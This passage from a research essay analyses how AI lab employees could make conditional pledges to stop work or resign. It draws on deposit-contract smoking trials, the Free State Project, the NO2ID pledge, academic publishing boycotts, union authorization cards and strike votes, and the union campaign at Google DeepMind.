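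The accounts still helped. Smokers offered one were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, depending on how the researchers treated people who took no test. The comparison includes the 89% who turned the offer down, so the effect on those who accepted was probably larger. At the time, Karlan was president of stickK, a company that sells such contracts, and Zinman was one of its advisers.

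Halpern, French and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, compared deposits with rewards among 2,538 people who were employees of the US pharmacy company CVS Caremark, or their friends and relatives. Smokers in the reward programmes could earn about $800 by quitting for six months. Those in the deposit programmes had to put up $150 of their own money, which they could earn back along with about $650. Another group received only the usual help, such as advice.

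| | Rewards | Deposits | Usual help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the offer** | 90.0% | 13.7% | Not applicable |
| **Gave up for six months, among everyone assigned** | 15.7% | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| **Gave up for six months, among those who accepted** | 17.1% | 52.3% | Not applicable |

The last row exaggerates the effect of deposits, because people willing to risk $150 were probably more determined to begin with. After adjusting for this, Halpern and colleagues estimated that deposits raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did, among the roughly one in seven smokers who would accept either. The true figure could plausibly be from 3 to 23 points. Rewards still helped more people overall, because so few accepted deposits.

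Half of the deposit programmes put smokers in groups of six and divided forfeited deposits among the members who quit smoking. This made little difference to how many people accepted. The researchers kept members anonymous so that nobody could undermine a competitor, but anonymity would be harder to arrange among colleagues.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by The Pharmaceutical Journal, wanted to know whether a smaller deposit would attract more people and work as well. Two trials that encouraged people in Uganda to return for another HIV test partly answer this. In *A pilot randomized trial of incentive strategies to promote HIV retesting*, the deposit was no larger than the payment participants received for their first test, and more than 90% made one. In *Financial incentives and deposit contracts to promote HIV retesting in Uganda*, the deposit was twice the payment, and only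 14% made one. People seem much more willing to risk money they have just received than money they already had.

Organisers could instead accept promises of future deposits, for example from shares that will vest next year. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021) tried something similar in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, where smokers on low incomes in Connecticut could commit rewards they had not yet earned. Such a promise is easier to make than a payment, but a signer who backed out of the pledge could also refuse to pay, leaving the agent with nothing to keep.

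### From cigarettes to resignations

The finding that few people agree to put down a deposit probably applies to lab employees too. Most of the smokers at CVS Caremark wanted to quit, and the deal offered them more than four times what they put in, yet few accepted it. A pledge would offer signers no such profit. However, lab employees can afford much larger deposits, and some would see a deposit as a way to prove they were serious.

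The finding that deposits change behaviour is harder to apply to signers. Smokers who quit are healthier and save money, so a deposit helps them do something that is already good for them. A signer who resigns may be much worse off financially, and the deposit has to outweigh that loss rather than a craving. The smokers also had no employer offering them money to continue. Resigning is easier in one respect, because it takes a single decision, while a smoker has to resist every day.

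That financial loss can be enormous. When Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, employees' stock options and restricted stock units (shares promised for later delivery) were worth $232.5 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) divides this by about 5,300 employees to get an average of $43.9 million. Early hires raise that average, and at least 400 of them would be worth $100 million or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*...). The average is a gross figure and doesn't measure how much an employee would forfeit by resigning.

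For someone who would forfeit $10 million by leaving, a $100,000 deposit offsets only 1% of the loss, and no deposit people would realistically make could offset the rest. But The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* reports that staff could sell up to $25 million of shares on the first day. An employee who has sold shares may find it easier to give up the rest, and has cash for a deposit. If the Ugandan results apply to much richer people, the weeks after such a sale would be a good time to ask for a deposit.

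### Publishing names

Many signers would care more about their reputation than about a deposit. Schelling notes that reputation can hold people to a position only if others know both what they promised and what they did. If organisers publish the names when the pledge reaches its threshold, anyone can check a month later who is still at work.

Publication also makes staying less attractive, because the signer's manager now knows about the promise to walk out. Staying may not fully restore the trust the manager had in them before.

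Secrecy before the trigger weakens this pressure, because a signer can withdraw without anyone noticing. Private confirmation weakens it further. If the trustees phone all 230 signers and publish only the names of those who confirm, the others never have to explain themselves.

Organisers could publish the totals, such as "230 signed and 170 confirmed", which would at least show how many had backed out. They could instead give the full list of signers to everyone who confirms. People might find it harder to let down colleagues who knew they had signed, but one confirmed signer loyal to the lab could give it all the names. Signers would need to agree to either arrangement when they joined.

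Reputation matters more to some signers than to others. A safety researcher may depend on the good opinion of other signers for future jobs and funding. An engineer who plans to move to an ordinary software company may not need it, and the new employer might prefer someone who hadn't walked out. Some signers may also have good reasons to stay, such as a sick child or a visa problem, so a published list should allow for exemptions agreed beforehand.

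### Risking a little at a time

Schelling imagines two people who have each agreed to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they take turns making small payments instead, neither risks more than one small payment at a time, and each payment gives the other person a reason to continue.

Signers can divide a stoppage in the same way. At $250,000 for three months, one day off work costs about $4,000. Suppose all 230 signers agree to begin with one day. If 210 take part, they have good reason to try a week. If only 90 do, those 90 have lost $4,000 each instead of $250,000. If the stoppage continues, the organisers could count participants every Friday and end it if fewer than 200 remained, so nobody would risk more than about $19,000 at a time on their colleagues' word.

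A one-day stoppage is weak evidence that signers would go through with a three-month one, because people who can spare $4,000 may not be able to spare much more. Resigning is hard to split into smaller steps, though signers could take unpaid leave together first.

People can also pay their deposits in installments. In the Philippines, clients who passed the test had made 21 deposits on average, while those who failed had made 7. Among those who failed, 89% had missed three deposits in a row, compared with 14% of those who passed. Missed deposits therefore give early warning of who is losing interest, though these figures don't prove that regular deposits helped people quit smoking. Organizers of a pledge could collect $2,000 a month from each signer and remove anyone who missed three payments. The total would then include only people who were still paying, although fewer people would sign.

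### Making it cheaper to keep the promise

Organisers can also pay signers who stop work. A $50,000 payment for stopping has the same effect on a signer's choice as losing a $50,000 deposit for not stopping. The results from CVS Caremark suggest that far more people would agree to the payment than to the deposit. But a sponsor has to pay everyone who stops, while a deposit costs nothing if everyone keeps their word.

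A hardship fund can also make a threat more believable. Schelling observes that when unions pool their strike funds, each union visibly has less reason to avoid a strike. This works only if the lab knows about the money, so organisers should announce the fund even if they hide the signers' names.

Replacing lab salaries in full would be expensive. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts Anthropic's staff costs at about $107,000 per worker per month. Paying 200 people that much for three months would cost $64 million. Paying them $30,000 a month, enough to cover most people's rent or mortgage, would cost $18 million for the same group and period. If 400 people stopped work, the same fund could pay each person only half as much, so sponsors need to plan for more participants than the threshold requires.

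Job offers can replace a fund, as Microsoft's did for OpenAI's staff in 2023. Organisations that want AI development to slow down have far fewer jobs to offer and are unlikely to match the pay. Their offers could still help people whose main worry is a career gap.

Signers on H-1B visas would also need a new sponsor quickly. The red-line proposal suggested that non-profits hire them and that grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving pay for the legal work, including applications for O-1A visas (for people of extraordinary ability). It acknowledged that taking on dozens of researchers at once could ruin a small organisation. Immigration officials might also be suspicious of an employer set up in advance to hire anyone who walked out.

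Several established non-profits could each prepare a few real vacancies, which would reduce these risks but help only a few people. The pledge could also let signers on visas choose a milder action, such as a joint statement. It would then have to count those who did so separately towards the threshold, so that nobody expected them to walk out.

### How large a deposit would need to be

The table shows the combined effect on one hypothetical signer, who earns $250,000 every three months and would lose $1 million by leaving the lab for good. The chance that the lab dismisses someone who stops work is 10% after one month and 20% after three. The support fund pays $30,000 a month for up to three months. The signer values keeping their word and their colleagues' respect at $150,000. The table leaves out the value of the pledge succeeding, because one person's absence will rarely decide whether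 it does.

| | Stop for one month | Stop for three months | Resign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost pay** | $83,000 | $250,000 | Included below |
| **Expected loss from leaving the lab** | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Support fund** | −$30,000 | −$90,000 | −$90,000 |
| **Value of keeping one's word** | −$150,000 | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| **Deposit needed to make acting worthwhile** | More than $3,000 | More than $210,000 | More than $760,000 |

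A deposit of $25,000 is more than enough for the one-month stoppage. The three-month stoppage would require a deposit about ten times as large, which few people would make. A resignation would require one nearly as large as the loss itself.

Honest signers also have to consider that they may be unable to keep the promise. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the pledge takes effect, and a 20% chance that an illness or family problem then keeps the signer at work without qualifying for an exemption. The expected loss is 6% of the deposit, or $1,500 on a $25,000 deposit and $15,000 on a $250,000 deposit. The larger loss could put off even someone who intends to keep the promise.

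The lab can still make a counter-offer. With a $25,000 deposit, the signer gains $22,000 by stopping work for a month, so an offer slightly above that would persuade them to keep working. If all 200 signers were in the same position, keeping them all at work would cost the lab about $4.4 million. Doubling the deposit to $50,000 would raise that cost to $9.4 million, but the pledge might then attract too few signers to take effect.

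## Whether people act once the threshold is met

The size of the deposit a pledge needs depends partly on how many signers would keep their word without one. No frontier lab's employees have had to keep such a pledge, because OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman back in 2023 before anyone had to leave. Outside AI, several campaigns have reached the day their signers were supposed to act.

### The Free State Project

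In July 2001 Jason Sorens, a doctoral student at Yale, proposed that 20,000 libertarians (people who want a much smaller government) move to one American state with a small population. Peterson (2016) explains the reasoning in *The Great American Disconnect*. Libertarian candidates had won a few million votes in 2000, but those votes were scattered across the country. If enough libertarians lived in one state, they might be able to change its laws.

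About 200 people wrote to Sorens within two weeks to say they wanted to take part. By September they had agreed on a pledge, which NHPR's *You Asked, We Answered* reproduces. Signers stated their "solemn intent" to move to the chosen state within five years of the 20,000th signature. Once there, they would make "the fullest practical effort" to limit the government's role to protecting life, liberty and property.

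NHPR, New Hampshire's public radio network, calls this an assurance contract and says each signer decided what it meant. Anyone can check whether a person has moved to a state, but not whether they are making the fullest practical political effort. "Intent" is also a weak word, because a person who meant to move in 2002 but had changed their mind by 2016 could say the statement was true when they signed it.

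More than 3,100 people had signed the Free State Project's pledge by May 2003, and the organisers gave themselves until September 2006 to reach 20,000, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Libertarian Group Eyes State Takeover* (2003). When the total reached 5,000 that summer, the signers voted on which of ten states to move to. Sorens recalls in *The Early Years of the Free State Project* that voters had to post a notarised ballot with photo identification at their own expense, and that just over 2,500 did. So about half the signers voted, despite the mild inconvenience, less than two years after the first of them had signed. Some of the others may not have minded which state won.

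The organisers announced on 1 October 2003 that New Hampshire had won. They hoped to quadruple their membership by 2005, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Libertarian Group Targets New Hampshire* (2003). Reason's *The Free State Project Gets Halfway There* reported that they missed the 2006 deadline and had only 10,000 signatures by early 2010. They needed six more years to collect the other 10,000.

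On 3 February 2016, the Free State Project (2016) announced that 20,000 people had signed and that this "triggers the move". The earliest signers had been waiting for more than 14 years. Many of the latest had joined in the preceding months, after the organisers began using social media tools to find likely supporters. Clicking on a pledge in response to an advertisement takes less commitment than having a ballot notarised, so the last few thousand signers may have been less likely to move than the first.

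### Who moved, and when

Almost 2,000 people moved before the Free State Project's main pledge reached its trigger of 20,000 signers, although they didn't have to. Some had made a second promise to move early. Reason's *Free State Update* describes a campaign for 1,000 "pioneers" who would move within two years, regardless of when the main pledge reached 20,000. It took almost a year to find them among about 7,500 members. According to the Free State Project's *Our History*, the campaign had produced 1,000 signers and over 400 movers by 2008. That suggests about 40% followed through, although the project doesn't say whether all 400 had signed the pioneers' pledge.

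The five years allowed by the main pledge ended in February 2021. Around that time, the Free State Project said it had more than 5,000 participants in New Hampshire and that over 19,000 others had pledged to move. Kitch (2021), in the Keene Sentinel article *When it began, ‘I had no idea what it would look like’*, reports 5,223 arrivals. The article seems to date this figure to 2016, which can't be right if the project was then reporting fewer than 2,000. Kitch also found that there was no precise tally and that the migration had fallen short of its target.

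| | People |
|---|---|
| **Signers at the trigger, February 2016** | 20,000 |
| **Had already moved** | About 2,000 |
| **Had still to move** | About 18,000 |
| **In New Hampshire when the five years ended** | About 5,200 |
| **Moved after the trigger** | About 3,200 |
| **Follow-through among those who had still to move** | About 18% |

If the early movers are included, 26% of the signers had moved by the deadline.

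Both percentages are probably too high. The project kept recruiting after 2016, so some of the 3,200 may have signed after the trigger. It also welcomes people who already lived in New Hampshire, and its count of participants there may include them. Sorens told an interviewer in 2016 that the state had about 5,000 "liberty activists", about 2,000 of whom had moved there. On the other hand, some people may have moved without telling the project, which would make the percentages lower than they should be.

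The organisers never expected most signers to move. A month after the trigger, they told Peterson they expected at least 6,000 more people, a third of those who had yet to move, but roughly half that number came.

The trigger may still have made a difference. About 160 people a year moved to New Hampshire from the time it was chosen until February 2016, and about 640 a year moved there in the next five years. Part of the increase must have come from having more signers. Frustration with Covid restrictions also brought people to the state, according to the Concord Monitor.

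More recent estimates are less precise. In April 2025 the project's director, Eric Brakey, estimated that 3,000 to 7,000 current residents had moved to New Hampshire because of the project (InDepthNH, 2025). In March 2026 the organisation told the Concord Monitor that 6,000 to 10,000 people had moved over 25 years. The second estimate should be higher because it includes people who have since left or died. But if the bottom of Brakey's range is right, the state has only about 1,000 more of these movers than in 2016, or 6% of the 18,000 who had yet to come. All these figures come from the project, and nobody seems to have made an independent count.

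The current version of the pledge has no threshold and no deadline. The organisers invite people who signed years ago to sign again and to state an intent to live in New Hampshire (Free State Project, *I am a Free Stater. Are you?*). Brakey told InDepthNH that supporters had raised $15,000 for online advertisements in neighbouring states, starting with Maine (*Free State Project Looks to Connect with People in Nearby States*, 2026). After the threshold was met, the organisers could no longer tell anyone to wait for it, and the project became an ordinary recruitment campaign.

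The Free State Project has nevertheless had some success. According to a libertarian group that rates legislators, libertarians and classical liberals made up about a quarter of the New Hampshire House by 2025. Many of them are locals, so the movers aren't responsible for all of this, but the project clearly didn't need 20,000 people to have an influence. A person who waited 14 years for the threshold could have been useful much earlier. The same could happen at a lab if organisers asked for 500 signatures when 100 people could already delay a model.

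### Refusing an identity card

PledgeBank was a British website for promises of the form "I will, if others will". In June 2005 Phil Booth, national coordinator of the campaign group NO2ID, used it to oppose the government's plan for national identity cards. He promised to refuse to register for a card, and to give £10 to a legal defence fund for people prosecuted for refusing, if 10,000 others promised the same.

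The pledge took about five weeks to reach this threshold. It had over 9,700 signatures on 14 July, according to Fleet Liberal Democrats' *So Close* (2005), and The Register's *No2ID pledge reaches 10,000 signature goal* (2005) reported four days later that it had passed 10,000. The final count was over 11,300, and in October the campaign launched a second pledge to find another 10,000 people, as Boing Boing (2005) reported.

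NO2ID had not yet asked anyone for money when the local Liberal Democrats wrote in July that the pledge had already "raised" more than £97,000. It called in the £10 donations in November 2007, more than two years after the threshold was met, because the law creating the cards had passed and the government was about to start taking fingerprints. Sharp (2007), in *Call in the Pledge*, expected about £110,000, which would require nearly everyone to pay. NO2ID doesn't appear to have published how many did.

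A count of the £10 payments would have been very useful, because the sum is small and bank statements are hard to dispute. If half the signers had failed to pay, few people would have expected them to risk a penalty by refusing to register. The organizers of a pledge at a lab could include a similar test by asking each signer for a small payment to the support fund as soon as the threshold is met, some weeks before anyone has to stop work.

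Most signers never had to decide whether to refuse, because Parliament abolished the cards in 2010, before British citizens had to register for them. The pledge may have helped to make the scheme look unworkable, but the parties that came to power that year had opposed the scheme anyway. The pledge met its threshold, with 11,300 people signing, but there is still no evidence of how many would have kept the harder part of their promise, which was to refuse.

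### Researchers and their publishers

Scientists have made larger promises about where they publish, though most were unconditional. In late 2000 a group of prominent biologists circulated an open letter, reproduced in *Early History*, calling for a free online library of research, the Public Library of Science. Signers pledged that from September 2001 they would publish in, edit, review for and subscribe to only journals that made their research papers free within six months of publication. The pledge set no threshold for the number of signers.

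Over 30,000 scientists signed the pledge between November 2000 and September 2001, according to Doyle (2004), who worked for the Public Library of Science. On 31 August, the day before the pledge took effect, the organisation wrote to them about the pledge's progress (Public Library of Science, 2001). Knight (2001) reported that the organisation's founders admitted too few journals had complied for a full boycott and suggested that supporters could publish in whichever journals came closest to meeting the conditions.

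Some signers intended to act. Michael Ashburner, a Cambridge biologist and one of the founders, said he would decline any invitation to publish through Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers (Davis, 2001, *27,000 scientists support challenge to restrictive journals*). But Russo (*New Adventures in Science Publishing*) judged that the effort had fallen "well short of initial objectives", and Downes summarised another article as finding little change in the signers' behaviour. No one seems to have counted how many kept the pledge.

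A threshold wouldn't have helped, because the letter had plenty of signatures but its signers lacked other places to publish. Resilience, which puts the final number of signatures at more than 34,000, explains that signers could not practically keep their promise because so few journals qualified. The founders responded by starting their own journals, which Downes says they had planned all along. A pledge to do only safety work could have the same problem if 500 people signed it and their lab had only 50 such jobs.

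The next large boycott asked for something easier. In 2012, after a blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, researchers began signing a public statement called the Cost of Knowledge. Signers could refuse to publish in Elsevier's journals, review papers for them or do editorial work for them, and could still use any other publisher. The statement had no threshold, and 15,034 people had signed it by May 2015 (CUNY 2015).

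In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) compiled publication lists for people who had signed a pledge not to publish with Elsevier, using sources such as Google Scholar and researchers' own websites. Because this was slow, they covered only chemistry and psychology, with about 500 signatories in each, according to Digital Scholarship. Of those who had published since signing, 38% had published in an Elsevier journal.

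Heyman and colleagues thought this figure was too pessimistic. Some signatories may not have known that Elsevier owned Cell Press, whose journals look different from Elsevier's others. Some had published in open-access journals, which arguably doesn't conflict with the boycott's purpose. But the study covered a fairly short period, and signatories who had kept their promise could still break it later.

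The other 62% didn't necessarily change their behaviour. Suppose a researcher publishes five papers, each of which would normally have a one in five chance of appearing in an Elsevier journal. Even if the researcher has forgotten about the boycott, the chance that none of them appears in one is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The study also doesn't cover reviewing, which journals usually keep confidential, so a signatory could break that promise without anyone outside the journal finding out.

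A much smaller group went further in 2015, when the entire editorial board of Lingua, an Elsevier linguistics journal, resigned and founded a replacement called Glossa. The editors already worked together and could discuss resigning beforehand, like the nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap. They would also run the new journal themselves, so they gave up less than researchers who leave a lab with nowhere to go.

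Free Our Knowledge comes closest to the secret pledges proposed for AI labs. Its organisers wanted academics to promise to support only free publishing systems owned by the research community. The Taper's *Free our Knowledge* (2018) describes how each promise would take effect only once enough people had made it, with names hidden until then so that nobody had to risk their livelihood. The campaign later became a general platform, Project Free Our Knowledge, where researchers can propose their own campaigns, which bind people either immediately or only after a threshold is met. *An open code pledge for the neuroscience community* describes one conditional campaign, begun at a 2021 neuroscience event, that asks researchers to share the code behind their results.

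The platform's main problem has been that too few people pledge. A campaign for preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, had stalled at around 70 pledges in psychology by 2021, short of its target. One organiser wondered whether the campaign needed a threshold and considered asking the 70 to go ahead without one. This was reasonable, because a psychologist loses very little by preregistering a study alone, and when acting alone isn't dangerous, a threshold mainly gives people a reason to wait.

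### The record compared

| Pledge | Condition | Time to reach it | Signers | Share who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free State Project** | 20,000 signers | Over 14 years | 20,000 | About 18% of those who had still to move, probably less |
| **Free State "pioneers"** | None linked to the 20,000 | Almost a year to find 1,000 | 1,000 | About 40%, possibly less |
| **NO2ID** | 10,000 other signers | About five weeks | Over 11,300 | Payments not published, refusal hardly tested |
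| **Public Library of Science** | None, fixed start date | Not applicable | Over 30,000 | Apparently few |
| **Elsevier boycott** | None | Not applicable | 15,034 by May 2015 | 62% of those who had published, in two fields |
| **Free Our Knowledge (preregistration)** | A set number of signers | Not reached by 2021 | About 70 in psychology | Nobody had to act |

Only two of these conditional pledges are known to have reached their thresholds, and only the Free State Project has a known follow-through rate. The evidence on whether people keep conditional pledges therefore comes largely from one group of American libertarians.

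The pattern fits the idea that people are more likely to act when acting is easier. Publishing elsewhere is easier than moving house, and more people did it. Moving has also become more expensive. The lack of affordable starter homes is the project's main obstacle to recruiting and keeping people, according to a proposal on the agenda of its 2025 conference. The Public Library of Science letter may also fit this idea, although signing it seemed to commit people to little more than the Elsevier boycott did. With so few journals to choose from, keeping that promise could have meant hardly publishing at all, which would end many scientific careers.

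The two Free State pledges give some evidence that delay makes people less likely to act. Both asked people to move to New Hampshire. The pioneers had two years to do it, while signers of the main pledge waited up to 14 years to learn whether they had to move and then had another five. The pioneers moved at more than twice the rate. But they were also the keenest 1,000 of about 7,500 members, so they might have moved at a higher rate under any schedule. By 2016 the most eager people had already moved, and the 18% rate is for those who had preferred to wait.

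Long delays also give people time to drop out. Sorens told NHPR that most of those who took part in the first online discussions were no longer active in any way. After a similar delay at a lab, many signers would have changed employers. If 15% of them leave each year and nobody replaces them, the largest share of signers who could still follow through falls quickly.

| Time between signing and the trigger | Signers still at the lab |
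|---|---|
| 1 year | 85% |
| 2 years | 72% |
| 5 years | 44% |
| 14 years | 10% |

Requiring signers to renew their pledges every six months would remove most of these people from the count. The Free State Project had no such rule, and its total of 20,000 included everyone who had signed since 2001 and had not asked to withdraw.

There is less evidence on whether people are more likely to keep a pledge when others can check. The Cost of Knowledge published its signatories' names, and anyone could look up their papers, which may have helped keep the compliance rate high. People who broke their pledge to move for the Free State Project had little to fear, because the project didn't publish a list of those who hadn't moved. But moving also demanded much more than the boycott and came after a much longer delay, so we can't tell from these cases how much each difference mattered. If lab employees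 pledged to stop work, their colleagues would know within a day who had come in anyway.

### What the rates would mean for 500 signers

Suppose 500 people at a lab have pledged to stop work for a month, and the pledge takes effect. The table applies the three rates from these campaigns to this group.

| Follow-through | Taken from | People who stop, out of 500 | Signers needed for 200 to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
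| 18% | Free State Project after the trigger | 90 | About 1,110 |
| 40% | Free State pioneers | 200 | 500 |
| 62% | Elsevier boycott | 310 | About 320 |

These differences are large enough to determine whether the stoppage works. Low follow-through also weakens the protection a threshold gives. At the middle rate, only 80 of 200 signers would stop work, and someone who felt safe among 200 might never have agreed to be one of 80. With a threshold of 50, which seems more achievable based on the July 2026 letter, the three rates would produce 9, 20 and 31 people.

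Organisers who need 200 people to act could wait for 500 signatures, to allow for signers who don't follow through. Asking signers to confirm after the threshold is met would also help, since they would be deciding whether to act on a specific date, such as next Monday, rather than some unknown date.

These rates may be badly wrong for a lab, and it isn't obvious whether they are too high or too low. Follow-through might be lower at a lab because a researcher could lose far more money than it costs to move to New Hampshire, and the Free State Project's signers had no employer paying them to stay where they were. But the lab's signers would work in the same buildings, would probably have signed within the past year and would have to give up only a month, all of which are better conditions for follow-through than the Free State Project had.

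Libertarians could also move one at a time. Someone who arrived in 2018 found thousands of like-minded people already there and didn't need the other signers to come that week. A stoppage is more like the walkouts in Granovetter's model, because people react to how many others join. If only 90 of the 500 stop work on the first morning, final participation could be close to zero, and if 310 do, it could rise above 62%. Strikes that follow strike votes are a closer match than the libertarians' move, since strikers also have to stop work together and against their employer's wishes.

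## What union authorization cards and strike votes show

Strikers face the same problem as signers of a conditional pledge, because each striker gives up pay and nobody wants to walk out almost alone. American unions deal with this by asking for support in stages, each with its own threshold.

| Stage | What the union needs | What a worker risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorization cards** | Signatures from 30% of the unit | Little, if the cards stay secret |
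| **Election** | A majority of the votes cast | Little, because the ballot is secret |
| **Strike vote** | Whatever the union's own rules require, often a majority or two thirds | Little until the leaders call a strike |
| **Strike** | Enough people to disrupt the work | Pay, and possibly the job |

An authorization card is a signed statement that a worker wants the union to represent them. The unit is the set of jobs the union hopes to represent, and it corresponds to a pledge's participant pool. Once 30% of the unit have signed, the union can ask the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections, to hold one. The union needs a majority of the votes cast, so if 600 people vote in a unit of 1,000, it needs 301 votes. Law360's *New NLRB Challenge May Make Elections Tougher For Unions* describes a legal challenge to this rule in October 2026.

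### Why organisers wait for more than 30%

Organisers usually wait to seek a vote until 60% or 70% of the unit have signed cards, because they expect to lose support before the vote. In a 1962 speech, Frank McCulloch, then chairman of the NLRB, compared cards with results in about 200 elections.

| Share of the unit that had signed cards | Elections | Share the union won |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 58 | 19% |
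| 50% to 70% | 87 | 48% |
| Over 70% | 57 | 74% |

These figures are old, but they suggest that a bare majority of cards guarantees little. Some people sign to please a colleague and then vote the other way in private. The employer also has several weeks to change people's minds. At a Brown-Forman distillery in Kentucky, a majority of employees signed cards. According to JD Supra's *NLRB’s Aggressive Bargaining Order Framework Rejected by Sixth Circuit as Agency Overreach*, the company then raised pay by $4 an hour and gave everyone a bottle of bourbon. The union lost the election. A lab that learned of a pledge could offer larger raises and gifts before the pledge took effect.

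The NLRB strengthened the legal effect of cards in a 2023 case about the building materials company Cemex. As Benesch explains, an employer presented with cards from a majority of workers must now either recognise the union or promptly ask for an election. If the employer then breaks the law in a way that interferes with a fair vote, the NLRB can order it to bargain with the union anyway.

This rule is now in doubt. In March 2026 a federal appeals court rejected it in the Brown-Forman case. In April another enforced the order against Cemex but declined to decide whether the rule was valid, according to the National Law Review. The Supreme Court refused to hear Cemex's appeal in October (Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*). Meanwhile, a judge applied the rule to Amazon, which had declined to ask for an election at a San Francisco warehouse where a majority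 of workers had signed cards (Genova Burns' *Cemex Bargaining Orders Survive Two Appeals But Cemex Fate Remains Insecure*, 2026).

The NLRB itself declined to overturn the rule in March, as Proskauer reports. But in August the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the agency would start rethinking decisions that favour unions. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (2026) describes student workers who have already withdrawn their election petition because a case might lead the new majority to end bargaining rights for students at private universities. Employees of an American lab would be safer planning to win an election than relying on cards.

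### Secret cards and public tests

The union gives its cards to the NLRB, which compares them with a list of employees and doesn't tell the employer who signed. The agency therefore acts as an escrow agent without any cryptography. The union also knows the names, so it can call on the signers later.

British unions offer similar secrecy. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* collects each signer's name and job title, and states that only two official bodies will see these details, never Google. The unions also use the information to map the workplace and find departments where they have little support.

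Signing a card in secret doesn't show what a person will do when managers are watching, so organisers run small public tests, which the American organiser Jane McAlevey called structure tests. They may ask people to wear the same badge on the same day, then sign a petition that managers will see, and later spend a lunch hour at a rally. If 700 people have signed cards but only 200 wear the badge, it is too early to call a strike. The first steps of a graduated pledge could test signers in the same way.

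More than 4,500 Google employees signed a petition for better job security, which asked the company to offer voluntary departures before making layoffs. Almost 100 came to the July 2026 rally at its California headquarters where organisers delivered the petition, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). That is about 2% of the signers, though the share was probably higher among those who worked close enough to come. Even so, an organiser who needed 1,000 people at a rally couldn't have counted on getting them from 4,500 signers.

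### From a strike vote to a strike

A strike vote usually gives union leaders permission to call a strike, which they may never use. In June 2023, 97% of voting Teamsters union members at the delivery company UPS authorised a strike. UPS agreed to a new contract the next month, and the workers did not strike. That August, 97% of voting United Auto Workers (UAW) members at Ford, General Motors and Stellantis also authorised a strike, which began in September.

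The votes were equally one-sided, so no one could have used them to predict which union would strike. The share of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023 also reached 97%, and they didn't have to follow through either. Members have good reason to vote yes even if they hope to avoid a strike, because a large majority strengthens their negotiators.

Official US statistics count large strikes but not strike votes, so there is no reliable national figure for how often a vote leads to a strike. Such a figure wouldn't measure follow-through. UPS workers, for example, didn't break a promise by not striking after the company settled, since their threat to strike had won them a contract. A better measure would be how many members stop work when their leaders call a strike.

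The UAW also called out fewer workers than its members had authorised. It began at three plants, with about 13,000 of the roughly 146,000 workers at the three companies, and called out more as talks continued. Organisers of a pledge could do the same. If 300 researchers had promised to stop work, the organisers could begin with the 30 whose absence would most delay the next model, and the other 270 could share the cost of supporting them.

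### How British recognition works since April 2026

In Britain, if an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides such cases. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made this easier from 6 April 2026. The CAC's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) describes the changes, and the last row of this table shows how they apply to a unit of 1,200 people.

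| | Before 6 April 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| **To apply** | 10% of the unit in the union, and evidence that a majority would probably support recognition | 10% of the unit in the union |
| **To win a ballot** | A majority of votes, including at least 40% of the whole unit | A majority of votes |
| **Yes votes needed if 600 of 1,200 vote** | 480 | 301 |

Ministers can lower the 10% requirement to as little as 2% after a consultation, according to Osborne Clarke.

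A union can now win recognition with very little support. If only 300 of the 1,200 voted, 151 would be enough. That threshold is reasonable for a decision that doesn't require anyone to stop work, but a union that won by 151 to 149 could hardly make a credible strike threat.

After accepting an application, the CAC asks both sides to agree on the bargaining unit, and decides for them if they can't. It decided the unit 13 times in the year to March 2026 and accepted the union's proposal in nine of those cases. The union may then skip the ballot if most of the unit are members. The CAC received 76 recognition applications that year, granted recognition without a ballot in 16 cases and held 11 ballots. The government guidance *When the union applies for statutory recognition* rules out applications from a union that has applied in the last three years, so a union that fails may have a long wait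 before it can try again.

A strike needs a separate postal or electronic ballot of the union's members, whether or not the employer recognises the union. At least half of those entitled to vote must take part. Parliament has voted to abolish this turnout rule, but as of August 2026 the government had set no date for the change, according to the TUC, the federation of British unions.

The result of a strike ballot is now valid for 12 months instead of six. Burges Salmon explains that the law also now protects strikers from dismissal for as long as a lawful strike continues, rather than for 12 weeks. Employers can still deduct pay for work that strikers don't do.

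### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind's London office have come closer than anyone else to forming a union at a frontier lab. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026).

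In early May 2026, a week after Google signed its Pentagon deal, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. The vote is weak evidence of support among DeepMind's staff as a whole. As Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, other employees had no vote, and the number of union members is not public. If 150 of roughly 1,000 staff were members and all of them voted, 98% would be 147 people, or about 15% of the staff.

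The employees asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, within 10 working days. They also had four demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military
- the return of the promise on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

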